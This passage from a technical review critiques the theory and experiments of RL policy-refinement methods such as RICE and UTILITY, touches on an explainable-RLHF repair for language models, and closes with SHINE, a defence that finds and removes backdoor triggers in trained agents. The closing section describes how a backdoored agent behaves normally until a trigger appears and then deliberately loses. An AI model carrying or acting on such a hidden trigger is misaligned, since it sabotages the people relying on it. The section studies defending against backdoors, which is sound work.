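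Removing the novelty bonus by setting λ to 0 noticeably reduced performance, but values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 gave similar results. The paper's appendix states that 0.01 was best everywhere except in selfish mining, but its table of settings also lists 0.001 for Hopper and Reacher. Since these values performed similarly, the discrepancy probably didn't affect the comparison much. A developer could start with p = 0.25 and λ = 0.01, then focus any further tuning on p.

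### Sparse rewards and agents trained by another algorithm

Exploration should help most when rewards are rare. Cheng and colleagues tested this with versions of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah that give no reward for progress until the robot has moved a certain distance from its starting point. That distance is 0.6 units for Hopper and Walker2d and 5 for HalfCheetah.

RICE improved faster than the other refinement methods in all three tasks and finished clearly ahead in Hopper and HalfCheetah. In Walker2d, continued PPO training did not get past the point where the original agent had stalled. The novelty bonus helped in these tasks, and values of p between 0.25 and 0.5 again worked well. The results appear only as learning curves, so the gains are hard to compare with those in the main table.

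Another experiment started with a Hopper agent trained by Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which learns and explores differently from PPO. Cheng and colleagues first trained a new policy network to imitate this agent, then refined the imitation with PPO-based methods. RICE again did best, while continued SAC training made little progress. But switching to PPO alone helped the agent past its plateau, so some of RICE's gain over continued SAC training came from the change of algorithm.

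## RICE's theoretical guarantee and the conditions it needs

Cheng and colleagues support their experiments with a mathematical argument about the *sub-optimality gap*, the difference in expected return between the best possible policy, π*, and the refined policy, π′. They conclude that starting from critical states puts a tighter upper limit on this gap than starting from randomly chosen visited states. The argument has four steps:

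1. Random actions are never better on average than the agent's own, so a mask network trained to maximise the return will find the states that matter.
2. Choosing critical states with this network is equivalent to sampling states from a better policy than the agent's.
3. A better policy gives better coverage of the states that π* visits.
4. The better the starting states cover those that π* visits, the lower the upper limit on the gap.

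Step 4 is a standard result. The other three steps depend on assumptions, and simple counterexamples that the RICE paper doesn't consider show that each can fail.

### When a random action is better than the agent's

Step 1 relies on the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, attribute to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). Suppose a second policy, π₂, plays an episode, and we judge each of its actions by the first policy's values. Written out for a single step, the advantage is

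A^π(s_t, a_t) = E[R(s_t, a_t) + γV^π(s_{t+1})] − V^π(s_t).

Now multiply the advantage at step t by γ^t and add up the whole episode. The value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Only the rewards that π₂ collected and the value of the first state are left. On average, therefore,

η(π₂) − η(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t A^π(s_t, a_t) ],

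where π₂ chooses the actions.

Let π₂ be the masked agent π_m. Where the mask keeps the agent's action, the average advantage is zero, because V^π(s) is already the average value of the agent's own choices. Only the randomised actions count. If Ā(s) is the average advantage of a random action in state s, and m(s) is the probability that the mask randomises there, then

η(π_m) − η(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t m(s_t) Ā(s_t) ].

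If Ā(s) is zero or negative in every state, no mask can raise the return. This is RICE's first theorem, and it justifies dropping StateMask's absolute value.

The theorem requires the agent to do at least as well as a single random action in every state. Cheng and colleagues consider this condition reasonable because a trained agent should perform much better than an untrained one, but that argument compares two complete policies. An agent can easily beat random play overall and still do worse than chance in a particular state. Even one such state matters, because the mask network is rewarded during training for finding states where random actions help.

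Suppose an agent has three actions in some state, worth 0, 1 and 1, and always takes the one worth 0. A random choice is worth 2/3 on average, so the mask network gains 2/3 plus the bonus α by randomising. It therefore learns to randomise and gives the state an importance close to zero. RICE will then rarely, if ever, restart training there, although the agent could gain more by changing its action in this state than in almost any other.

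Cheng and colleagues had already seen this kind of failure when they tested PPOMask on weak agents. They report that the masked agents outperformed the originals. In Breakthrough, the half-trained agent had an average return of −0.39, so the 28.57 per cent difference means that random actions raised its return to roughly −0.28. RICE's theorem rules out any such increase if its assumption holds, so the assumption must have been false for that agent.

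The agents in the RICE experiments had mostly trained until they stopped improving, and RICE's mask network had about the same fidelity as StateMask's. States where the agent did worse than chance were therefore probably uncommon. The assumption is least likely to hold for weak agents, which have the most to gain from refinement.

### A state that matters and a state where the agent errs

Even where the assumption holds, the mask network measures how much the agent would lose by acting at random, while a repair depends on how much it could gain by acting better. These quantities can be very different, as four invented states show. In each state, the agent has three actions and always takes the same one. The loss is the value of that action minus the average value of all three, and the possible gain is the value of the best action minus the value of the one the agent takes.

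| Values of the three actions | Value of the agent's action | Loss from a random action | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.6 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.67 | 1 |

RICE's objective favours the first state, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The second state satisfies the theorem's assumption, since the agent does slightly better than chance there, but it could easily rank below other states in the same episode because its loss is low. The last state ranks lowest even though it offers the largest gain.

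StateMask's original objective would treat the last state as critical, because randomising the action there changes the return by 0.67 and the objective counts increases and decreases alike. It would still rank the first state as high as the last, and the second far below both.

In practice, the two quantities are often correlated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are. For example, a driver at a busy junction can lose a lot by acting at random and may also be making a mistake there.

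### Critical states and the supposed better policy

Step 2 is about how often a policy visits each state. Cheng and colleagues use the discounted visitation distribution,

D^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s),

which is the share of its time that π spends in state s, with early steps counting for more. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

Cheng and colleagues describe the choice of critical states as a reweighting, in which the mask network multiplies D^π(s) by a weight w(s). According to their lemma, the result is the visitation distribution of an improved policy, π̂. They begin the proof with w(s) but then replace it with w(s, a), which also depends on the action, because they say the mask network "implicitly considers the current action". They assume this weight is larger for actions with a higher value Q^π(s, a). The reweighting would then shift probability towards better actions,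 and they correctly prove that a policy changed in this way has at least as high a return as π.

The difficulty is that the mask network receives only the state, so it gives every action in that state the same weight. Suppose the agent spends 10 per cent of its time in a state and moves up on 75 per cent of those occasions. Moving up in that state then accounts for 7.5 per cent of all its steps, and moving down for 2.5 per cent. If the mask network triples the state's weight, these shares become 22.5 and 7.5 per cent before rescaling, and the agent still moves up three times as often as it moves down. In general, the weight cancels:

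π̂(a|s) = w(s) D^π(s) π(a|s) / (w(s) D^π(s)) = π(a|s).

The "improved" policy is the same as the original, because the importance score can't make one action more likely than another. The score does reflect how good the agent's usual action is, which may be what Cheng and colleagues mean by "implicitly".

A second problem is that the reweighted distribution may not belong to any policy, and a weight that depended on the action wouldn't necessarily solve this. For example, in a corridor with a start, a middle and an end, every action might move the agent forward until it reaches the end, where it stays. With γ = 0.9, every policy then spends 10 per cent of its discounted time at the start, 9 per cent in the middle and 81 per cent at the end. If the mask network always selects the middle, the distribution of critical states puts 100 per cent there. No policy can match that, because the agent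 has to pass through the start to reach the middle and can't stay in the middle.

RICE can still work as an algorithm, because a simulator can restart an episode in the middle of the corridor whether or not any policy could spend all its time there. But step 3 compares policies, so without a better policy π̂ it implies nothing about critical states.

### Higher return with worse coverage

Step 3 uses the *mismatch coefficient*,

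max_s D^{π*}(s) / D^π(s),

which is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often π does. A coefficient of 1 means that π visits every state exactly as often as π* does. If π* spends 20 per cent of its time in a state where π spends 1 per cent, the coefficient is at least 20, and if π never goes there it is infinite.

Cheng and colleagues make two assumptions about this coefficient. The first is that it is finite for the agent that needs refinement, which means the agent at least sometimes visits every state that π* visits. They point out that this is weaker than requiring the agent to have tried every good action in those states. A neural network seldom gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so the coefficient will often be finite but very large. If reaching a state takes five unusual actions in a row, and the agent takes each with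 probability 0.1, it gets there once in 100,000 attempts on average.

The second assumption is that a policy with a higher return never has a larger mismatch coefficient. This is false even in a very simple task. Suppose an agent chooses once among three end states, worth 0, 0.6 and 1. The optimal policy always chooses the state worth 1.

| Policy | Expected return | Mismatch coefficient |
|---|---|---|
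| Each end state equally often | 0.533 | 3 |
| Always the state worth 0.6 | 0.600 | infinite |
| 0.6 in 98% of episodes, each other state in 1% | 0.598 | 100 |

Both specialised policies earn more than the uniform one but have much worse coverage. The last row shows that coverage can be poor even when a policy does visit the best state. RICE is meant to help this kind of agent, one stuck in a local optimum.

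Cheng and colleagues check the second assumption in a two-state task, where it holds if rewards depend only on the state. A policy that spends more time in one state must spend less in the other, so it can raise its return only by moving closer to the optimal policy. For example, if π* spends 80 per cent of its time in the better state, a policy that spends 40 per cent there has a coefficient of 2, and one that spends 60 per cent there has a coefficient of 1.33. With three states, however, a policy can raise its return by moving visits from the worst state to the middle one, even while visiting the best state less often.

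Kakade and Langford, whose paper Cheng and colleagues cite for their bound, give an example that also casts doubt on the assumption. They followed a policy as it learned by gradient ascent in a task with two states, i and j, where rewards depend on both the state and the action. As the policy learned to stay in i, it visited j less often, which slowed learning at j. The share of time spent in j fell from 0.2 to as little as 10⁻⁷, while the average reward stayed flat for a long time. If the best policy spends nearly all its time in j, the mismatch coefficient rose from about 5 to about 10 million during training.

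Kakade and Langford addressed this problem by restarting the agent from a more uniform spread of states, including unlikely ones. RICE also changes where the agent starts, but concentrates on a few states the agent already visits. Agarwal and colleagues note that guaranteeing a small mismatch coefficient would require a starting distribution built with knowledge of the optimal policy. A mask network trained on the existing agent doesn't provide that knowledge.

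### What the final bound guarantees

Step 4 applies the performance difference lemma again, this time to π* and the refined policy π′. Suppose training has gone on until there is little left to gain by changing one action at a time. Formally, the advantage of the best action, averaged over the states that π′ visits when it starts from the mixed distribution μ, is below a small number ε. Cheng and colleagues then derive the limit as follows:

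1. The gap between π* and π′ is 1/(1 − γ) times the average advantage, judged by π′'s values, of π*'s actions in the states that π* visits.
2. ε describes the states that π′ visits, not those that π* visits. Multiplying by the largest ratio between the two sets of visits corrects for the difference.
3. An episode's first step alone accounts for a share 1 − γ of the discounted visits, so π′ visits each state s with a share of at least (1 − γ)μ(s). Using this minimum adds a second factor of 1/(1 − γ).
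4. A share p of episodes starts from critical states, so μ(s) is at least p times their distribution. This adds a factor of 1/p. (The proof writes β for p.)

If critical states really follow the visitation distribution of a better policy π̂, the result is

η(π*) − η(π′) ≤ ε / (p(1 − γ)²) × max_s D^{π*}(s) / D^{π̂}(s).

Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar inequality and explain that it lets training start from one distribution and still give a guarantee for another, provided the starting distribution covers the states an optimal policy visits. They also show that methods that simply follow the gradient cannot avoid some dependence on coverage. This dependence disappears for the natural policy gradient, a more sophisticated relative of PPO, when the gradients are exact and every action in every state has its own parameter. Neither condition holds for a neural network that learns from sampled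 episodes.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. RICE's usual settings of p = 0.25 and p = 0.5 raise it to 40,000 and 20,000. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a discounted return above 100, so a limit of 100 or more is uninformative. At p = 0.25, ε must be below 0.0025 for the limit to be informative even with perfect coverage, and below 0.000025 with a mismatch coefficient of 100. Cheng and colleagues don't estimate ε or the coefficient in their experiments, so developers can't use the formula to determine how close a refined agent is to the best possible one.

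The formula also gives the wrong advice about p. The limit is lowest at p = 1, where every episode starts from a critical state, yet this setting did badly in the experiments. The reason is that the last step of the proof discards the normal starts. The previous line still includes them:

η(π*) − η(π′) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × max_s D^{π*}(s) / μ(s).

This version does support mixing, because the ratio becomes infinite if training starts only from critical states and the normal starting state is never one of them.

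But it also undermines the comparison with random states. Suppose the agent and π* both pass through the same ten states, and the mask network always selects the sixth. RICE then starts episodes only from the first and the sixth, so μ is zero for the other eight and the limit is infinite. Choosing randomly among the visited states would cover all ten and give a finite limit. Cheng and colleagues avoid this result only by using the lemma in step 2 to treat critical states as visits by a better policy. In practice, an agent that starts from the first state will usually pass through the other nine, so RICE may still work well, but the bound can't show that its starting states are better than random ones.

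Even a valid proof of a tighter bound wouldn't show that RICE produces a better agent. If one method guarantees a gap below 80 and another a gap below 40, the second could still have the larger actual gap, such as 10 against 5. The claim also compares the mismatch coefficients as if ε were the same for both methods, but ε depends on how well each training run went. Suppose critical states give a coefficient of 2 and an ε of 0.003, while random states give 3 and 0.001. The products are 0.006 and 0.003, so random states have the lower bound despite their worse coverage. The bound also leaves out the novelty bonus.

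### Failures that the authors report

Cheng and colleagues tested RICE on an agent with extremely poor coverage in the continuous version of Mountain Car, where a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. After a million steps of PPO training, the agent still often got stuck at the start and had seen only a small range of states around it. RICE gave no meaningful help because, with no useful critical states to restart from, it amounted to exploration with random network distillation alone.

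This is expected from how the mask network learns. If the car fails no matter what it does at any one step, random actions barely affect the result, so no state stands out. The useful states are further up the slopes, where the agent has never been. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend RICE for a "warm start", where the agent already visits most of the right states but may choose the wrong actions there.

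RICE also suggests, but does not test, two ways to filter out critical states where the agent already takes the best action. One is to check whether the policy has converged. The other is to use temporal-difference errors, which measure the difference between the agent's value estimate for a state and the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the following state.

Convergence is a doubtful criterion for an agent stuck in a local optimum, since the agent may have settled firmly on a wrong action. Temporal-difference errors have a related weakness because they measure how accurately the agent predicts the results of its own behaviour. An agent that always chooses the end state worth 0.6 can predict 0.6 perfectly. A more direct filter, similar to Yu and colleagues' trials on the mining agent, would be to reset the simulator to each critical state, try the alternative actions several times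 and keep the state only if one of them did better.

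## Liu and Zhu: explanations that reshape the reward and constrain the policy

A filter of that kind compares what the agent did with what it could have done. Liu and Zhu (2025), in *UTILITY*, make this comparison part of the explanation. They object that EDGE, StateMask and RICE find the states that most influence the return but don't explain why the agent falls short of the best return. Their method, of the same name, explains this at two levels. The high-level explanation is a reward function that the agent appears to be maximising. The low-level explanation is a list of the agent's worst mistakes, each given as a state and the action the agent took there.

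The refinement uses the high-level explanation to change the reward and the low-level one to limit how often the agent repeats its mistakes. Episodes start from the usual initial states, not from critical states. A developer needs recordings of the agent, the true reward function and an environment to train in, but not the agent's network or value estimates.

### The reward the agent seems to maximise

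Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make recorded behaviour optimal. Liu and Zhu use a maximum-likelihood version, which searches for a reward R̂ whose optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. It produces both R̂ and a policy that imitates the agent.

Liu and Zhu illustrate the result with a simulated drone that must fly from the lower-left corner of a map to a goal in the upper right. The true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the drone misses the goal. A heat map of R̂ looks very different from one of the true reward R, and this difference is the high-level explanation. Nobody can read such a map for a robot with dozens of joint positions and speeds, which is one reason for adding a low-level explanation.

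### Finding the mistakes

Each recorded state and action gets a "misleading level",

l(s, a) = max_a′ Q^π(s, a′) − Q^π(s, a).

This is the possible gain from the earlier example of four invented states, so the state that RICE's mask network ranks last in that example ranks first here. A pair is misleading if its level l is above zero, and the K pairs with the highest levels form the low-level explanation, C.

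Liu and Zhu justify the measure with a standard result. If the agent takes only the actions with the highest Q^π in every state, its values satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max_a′ Q(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the next state. Only the best possible values satisfy this equation, so an agent that falls short must have a misleading pair somewhere.

However, that pair may not be in the recordings. Suppose an agent can go through a left door to a reward of 0.6, or through a right door to a room with two buttons, worth 0 and 1. The agent always goes left, and if someone put it in the room, it would press the worthless button. Going right is therefore worth 0 to this agent, so going left isn't misleading. The mistake is its choice of button, in a room it never enters.

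The method also has to estimate Q^π. Liu and Zhu have no access to the agent, so they use the imitating policy. They run it many times from each sampled state and action, average the returns and train a neural network on the averages. The samples come from running the policy, but the maximum in the formula covers every action, including ones the policy rarely takes. If the network overestimates the value of one of those actions, a sensible action will look like a mistake.

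### A costly detour

In a simple example, an agent at a junction in a small grid always goes up, which takes it to the goal in four moves, although going right would take two. The junction is the only place where it has a choice. Each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal adds 10, so the undiscounted return is 8 for the short route and 6 for the detour.

At the low level, the action-value is 6 for going up and 8 for going right, so going up is a misleading action with a level of 2. At the high level, R̂ has to make the detour the better route. For example, inverse reinforcement learning might infer that going up at the junction has a reward of 2 instead of −1. The detour would then be worth 9, and R − R̂ would be −3 for going up there and 0 for every other move.

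But the same recordings fit a reward that gives −4 for going right. The short route would then be worth 5, less than the detour's 6, and R − R̂ would be +3 for going right. We can't tell from the recordings whether the agent overrates the detour or underrates the short route. Liu and Zhu put R̂ on the same scale as R before comparing them, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity.

### Two nested problems

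*Reward shaping* changes the reward during training to make good behaviour easier to learn, but the agent may learn to collect the extra reward instead of doing the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any function of the state, avoids this. Over an episode, these terms cancel except for the one from the first state, which the agent's actions can't affect.

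UTILITY doesn't restrict itself to such terms. Its shaped reward is

R_θ(s, a) = R(s, a) + θ(s, a) [R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)],

where θ is a learned function. In the detour example, θ = 0 leaves the reward alone. If θ = 1, going up costs 4 instead of 1, and the short route leads by 5 points instead of 2. If θ = −1, the shaped reward equals R̂ and teaches the agent to take the detour again. The method therefore has to test each θ against the true reward.

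This makes the refinement a *bi-level optimisation* problem, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. Choosing a learning rate is a familiar example. The lower level trains a network at a given rate, and the upper level looks for the rate whose network does best on new data. In UTILITY, the upper level chooses θ to

maximise η(π_θ),

where η uses the true reward. The lower level finds π_θ, the policy π′ that

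maximises η_θ(π′) + H(π′), subject to η_c(π′) ≤ b.

η_θ is the expected return under the shaped reward, and H is the policy's *entropy*, which is higher when the policy's choices are more random and so encourages exploration. Each misleading pair in C has a positive cost, and all other pairs have zero cost. The expected total cost of an episode, η_c, must not exceed the budget b.

Liu and Zhu say that they could have trained a network to produce the shaped reward directly, but that it would have had to search a very large space of functions. Their own search space is hardly smaller, because θ can take a different value for every state and action and so can produce any reward wherever R and R̂ differ. If R − R̂ helps, it's more likely because it gives the search a better starting point.

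### One iteration of the algorithm

The algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty with a Lagrange multiplier λ, so the lower-level agent trains on the reward R_θ − λc, where c is the cost. The best policy for this reward takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q includes the penalties and the entropy bonus. One iteration has four steps:

1. Keep θ and λ fixed, and improve the policy for a few updates.
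2. Estimate the policy's cost. Raise λ if the cost is over budget and lower it if the cost is under budget.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 a set number of times, then compute a policy for the average λ.
4. Estimate how a small change in θ would affect this policy's true return, including the resulting change in λ, and move θ in the direction that raises the return.

In the detour example, suppose going up has a cost of 1 and the budget b is 0.05. With θ = 0 and λ = 0, the policy goes up with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12 per cent. This exceeds the budget, so λ rises to about 0.94, at which point the agent goes up 5 per cent of the time and its true return is 7.9.

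Shaping has a similar effect without the constraint. At θ = 0, the true return rises by about 0.63 per unit of θ for going up. A step of size 1 moves θ to 0.63, which cuts the detour from 12 per cent to 2 per cent.

An exact solver would earn 7.76 without either explanation, since the true reward favours the short route. The explanations can only matter when that route is hard to learn through ordinary training. Shaping then widens the reward gap between the routes, and the penalty discourages the old behaviour.

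Combining the two exposes a problem in the algorithm. While the budget is binding, changing θ has no effect in this example, because λ adjusts to keep the detour at 5 per cent. If θ has already cut the detour to 2 per cent, the policy is under budget and λ keeps falling. StateMask's update stops λ at zero, but Liu and Zhu's published update does not. Below zero the penalty becomes a bonus, so the agent would take the detour more often until it had used the whole budget, with λ settling near −0.95. Liu and Zhu may have prevented this in their code, but in their proof too, the policy uses exactly the budget.

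In the robot tasks, the constraint would almost never apply if the cost function were taken literally, because C is a finite list of exact state-action pairs. EDGE's look-up table has the same weakness. The constraint did affect the results, so the cost presumably extended to similar pairs, but the paper doesn't explain how.

### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and Zhu first prove that the lower level has a single solution for each θ. Without this, the upper level couldn't assign a definite return to θ.

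Their convergence theorem is about the gradient of the true return with respect to θ. It assumes that the shaped reward and its first and second derivatives with respect to θ are bounded. Suppose there are N updates of θ, with M updates of λ for each, and both step sizes shrink as 1/n^κ, with κ between ½ and 1. The average squared gradient is then at most of the order of

1/N^(1−κ) + 1/M^(2−2κ) + γ^(2M).

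With κ = 0.6, cutting the term in N tenfold takes about 316 times as many updates. The gradient can also be close to zero when the agent is stuck in a local optimum far from the best policy.

A stronger theorem states that the return approaches the best possible value as N and M go to infinity. It requires a finite number of states and actions, and a step size for θ of at most (1 − γ)³/8, possibly less. With γ = 0.99, (1 − γ)³/8 is 0.000000125.

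Neither theorem covers the neural networks in the experiments. The robots have continuous states and actions, so the global guarantee does not apply. The convergence theorem allows continuous spaces, but it assumes that each policy's values and costs are calculated exactly, whereas the experiments estimate them from samples.

The global guarantee also fails in the detour example, which has only a few states. The lower-level solution uses the whole budget, so with b = 0.05 the agent takes the detour 5 per cent of the time and earns 7.9 for any θ, while the best policy earns 8. The proof assumes that the policy avoids the misleading pairs completely. This would require b = 0, which no finite penalty can achieve because exp(Q) is never zero.

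Another step in the proof is wrong even without a constraint. Liu and Zhu adapt a result that Agarwal and colleagues proved for policies with a separate parameter for each action in each state. They argue that if changing θ affects every action-value, the gradient for θ can reach zero only when the gradient for the action-values does too. But suppose θ has a single parameter, which raises the values of both routes equally. Changing it doesn't affect the agent's choice, so its gradient is zero however often the agent takes the detour. Agarwal and colleagues also require training to start in every state with some probability, and Liu and Zhu's theorem omits this condition.

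In their survey, Cheng and colleagues repeat the claim that the algorithm guarantees global optimality, without mentioning its conditions.

### Results on simulated robots

Liu and Zhu tested UTILITY on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. They trained agents with SAC until the agents stopped improving, then refined them with UTILITY and, for comparison, with RICE, self-imitation learning and learning intrinsic rewards (LIR), which learns an extra reward without using an explanation. They left out StateMask and EDGE because the RICE paper had reported that RICE outperformed both.

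Each task had an ordinary version and a delayed one, in which the agent received its accumulated reward only every 20 steps. The table gives the average final reward over five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets. Episodes lasted only 100 steps, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the RICE paper.

| Task | SAC | RICE | Self-imitation | LIR | UTILITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, delayed | 383.45 (45.50) | 456.14 (36.32) | 510.34 (39.28) | 548.28 (47.94) | 715.96 (42.78) |
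| Hopper, delayed | 192.90 (27.18) | 232.55 (16.96) | 263.46 (20.72) | 247.27 (31.93) | 317.99 (19.62) |
| Walker2d, delayed | 134.91 (20.80) | 177.45 (20.14) | 172.28 (24.57) | 204.72 (25.99) | 242.63 (14.11) |
| Ant, delayed | 68.11 (12.52) | 77.01 (10.89) | 81.05 (13.43) | 78.23 (13.11) | 105.80 (14.38) |
| HalfCheetah | 686.40 (41.24) | 701.44 (45.83) | 716.62 (39.17) | 718.25 (42.10) | 824.42 (42.18) |
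| Hopper | 238.14 (29.94) | 242.99 (19.10) | 264.86 (27.11) | 277.58 (22.69) | 348.16 (26.32) |
| Walker2d | 182.21 (24.14) | 189.19 (39.11) | 197.63 (21.39) | 214.16 (21.24) | 269.14 (25.08) |
| Ant | 299.79 (26.53) | 322.26 (34.15) | 340.14 (26.53) | 351.14 (28.92) | 421.63 (25.16) |

UTILITY comes first in every task, usually by more than a standard deviation. It improved the agents by 55 to 87 per cent with delayed rewards and by 20 to 48 per cent with ordinary ones. Liu and Zhu attribute part of the larger gain to the shaped reward, which gives the agent feedback at every step. However, their formulas assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, while a delayed reward depends on the previous 20 steps. They don't explain how they calculated R − R̂ in the delayed-reward tasks.

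RICE did much worse than UTILITY, but the comparison may have been unfair to RICE. Its refinement was designed around PPO, while here it ran with SAC. The paper doesn't report which settings RICE used, whether anyone tuned them, or whether UTILITY's learning curves include the interaction needed to learn R̂ and estimate the action-values.

Liu and Zhu report no running times. The experiments ran on a laptop with an RTX 3080 graphics card, so the amount of computation can't have been enormous, but three nested loops can require many policy updates. In the theoretical version, the first update of λ follows one policy update, the second follows two more, and so on. Ten updates of λ therefore require 55 policy updates, and 200 updates of θ would require at least 11,000. Liu and Zhu reduce this number by starting each round from the previous policy instead of a new one.

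### Testing the two explanations separately

Liu and Zhu also ran UTILITY with only the shaping or only the constraint. In another test, they learned a shaping reward without R − R̂, and in a further one, they applied the constraint to RICE's critical states instead of the misleading pairs. The table gives the change in average reward relative to the SAC agent.

| Task | Both | Shaping only | Shaping without R − R̂ | Constraint only | Constraint on RICE's states |
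|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, delayed | +332.51 | +312.18 | +227.63 | +38.70 | −14.31 |
| Hopper, delayed | +125.09 | +96.20 | +62.28 | +17.22 | −11.45 |
| Walker2d, delayed | +107.72 | +76.46 | +56.24 | +40.75 | +5.35 |
| Ant, delayed | +37.69 | +20.07 | +9.00 | +7.05 | −5.00 |
| HalfCheetah | +138.02 | +77.85 | +24.59 | +14.79 | −14.25 |
| Hopper | +110.02 | +73.64 | +40.98 | +30.01 | −27.11 |
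| Walker2d | +86.93 | +59.97 | +30.94 | +14.56 | −5.02 |
| Ant | +121.84 | +96.26 | +59.35 | +17.33 | −11.60 |

Shaping alone achieved 53 to 94 per cent of the full gain. Much of that didn't depend on the explanation, because shaping without R − R̂ kept 32 to 74 per cent of the shaping gain. It did about as well as LIR, doing better in four tasks and worse in four.

Still, R − R̂ helped in all eight tasks. With five runs per task, the advantage was between 1.7 and 3.6 times its standard error. The result on a single task could therefore be misleading, but eight results in the same direction are fairly convincing. This is stronger evidence that an explanation helps than most of the earlier papers have, because the comparison removes the explanation and keeps the rest of the shaping.

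The constraint contributed less on its own. In Liu and Zhu's own results, RICE beat the constraint alone in six of the eight tasks (all four delayed tasks and the ordinary versions of HalfCheetah and Ant), although some of these differences are tiny. This contradicts their claim that the constraint alone beats RICE. The constraint seems more useful alongside shaping, since in six tasks the full method gained more than the two separate gains combined.

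Constraining RICE's critical states made the agent worse in seven of eight tasks. This confirms that influential states are often not mistakes, but it's a poor test of RICE, which selects states for the agent to practise in, not states to avoid. A fairer comparison would have used RICE's refinement in two runs, restarting training from the misleading pairs in one and from the critical states in the other.

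Liu and Zhu describe all these gains as evidence of "fidelity", by which they mean that the explanation is correct. StateMask and RICE use the word differently, to refer to the effect of random actions. A gain after refinement doesn't prove that the explanation is correct, because an inaccurate R̂ could still produce a useful shaping reward.

### Extending the idea to language models

Liu and Zhu suggest repeating the whole procedure, with new explanations of each refined agent, but they tried only one round. In later work, they apply the same principle to language models, finding the cause of a failure and then correcting it.

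Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, start with a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model is trained to give responses that the reward model scores highly. When the language model gives a bad response, they look for the human choices that led the reward model to score it highly.

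The method represents each choice by the difference between the reward model's internal features for the preferred and rejected responses. It then searches for a small set of nearby choices whose weighted average matches the features of the bad response as closely as possible. Finally, it makes the reward model unlearn those choices and retrains the language model on the prompts that led to bad responses, while keeping its answers to other prompts close to what they were.

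Liu and colleagues report that this improves the model. But the explanation identifies training data instead of actions, and the repair uses neither R̂ nor a list of misleading pairs, so the result doesn't test UTILITY. Their method also assumes that the human choices contain misleading information. If the data simply lack an example of a good response, there may be nothing harmful to unlearn.

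## Extensions to backdoored agents, teams of agents and new learners

Liu and colleagues' repair for language models assumes that something in the training data caused the bad responses. An attacker can also plant such a cause. An agent with a *backdoor* plays normally until it meets a particular signal, the *trigger*, and then starts to lose. A developer who takes a trained agent from someone else may not know that the trigger exists. *SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses explanations of the agent's lost games to find the trigger, then retrains the agent to ignore it. Cheng and colleagues' survey lists SHINE as a defence against attacks, not as policy refinement, but SHINE also starts by scoring time steps and ends by retraining the agent.

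### Finding the trigger

SHINE deals with triggers that are either a small patch of pixels on the screen or a sequence of moves by an opponent, such as standing still for a few steps. The defender can record the agent in an environment where the attacker may show the trigger, but doesn't know when it appears or what it looks like.

The first stage finds the steps where the trigger was probably present. Yuan and colleagues fit EDGE's model to the recordings and take the steps with the largest weights in the lost games. SHINE sets the weights separately for each game, unlike EDGE's own repair, because the trigger can appear at a different step each time.

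The second stage looks for the features that drove the agent's actions at those steps. It learns a single mask for all the steps, which should hide as much of the state as possible without changing the agent's actions.

Suppose a state consists of the ball's height, the paddle's height and one corner pixel. When the pixel lights up, the agent moves down regardless of the ball. Hiding the pixel then changes the action but hiding both heights doesn't, so the mask keeps only the pixel. If the first stage selected many normal states by mistake, the mask would have to keep the ball's height too, because the agent's action depends on it in those states, and the supposed trigger would include part of the game.

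If the trigger is a pixel patch, SHINE averages the values of the kept features over the selected steps and treats the result as the trigger. If the trigger is an opponent's moves, it averages a sequence of states instead. It discards any candidate pixel trigger that covers too much of the state, for example more than 5 per cent of the features.

### Retraining the agent to ignore it

The retrained policy π′ should earn more when the trigger appears and behave as before when it doesn't. SHINE therefore tries to

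maximise L(π′), subject to D_all(π, π′) ≤ ε and D_clean(π, π′) ≤ ε,

where L estimates the return in the environment with the trigger. D_all is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities over all states in that environment, and D_clean is the same average over states without the trigger. To find clean states, SHINE compares the masked part of each state with the trigger it has identified. If the two differ enough, it counts the state as clean.

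Taken literally, the limit on D_all would prevent the repair. Yuan and colleagues set ε to 0.01. If the trigger appears in a tenth of the states, the average divergence in those states can be at most 0.1. With two possible actions, an agent that takes the wrong one 95 per cent of the time would, at best, still take it about 79 per cent of the time after retraining. The limit on D_all presumably applies to each update, as in PPO, while the limit on D_clean applies to the retraining as a whole.

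Yuan and colleagues claim two guarantees. The first is that the return with the trigger doesn't fall. It comes from the same trust-region result as StateMask's guarantee, and SHINE takes similar shortcuts in practice. The second is that the return without the trigger stays close to its old value:

|η(π) − η(π′)| ≤ C × max KL,

where max KL is the largest divergence in any clean state and C is a constant.

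The second inequality is wrong as stated. Suppose an agent chooses once between rewards of 1 and 0, with equal probability. If it chooses the better reward 51 per cent of the time instead, its return changes by 0.01 and the divergence is 0.0002, so C must be at least 50. If the probability rises only to 50.1 per cent, the return changes by 0.001 and the divergence is 0.000002, so C must be at least 500. The required C grows without limit as the change shrinks, so no constant works. A similar bound does hold with the square root of the divergence, so small changes in clean states still keep the return close to its old value, but not as close as the formula implies. Neither guarantee establishes whether SHINE has found the real trigger.

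### Results against backdoors

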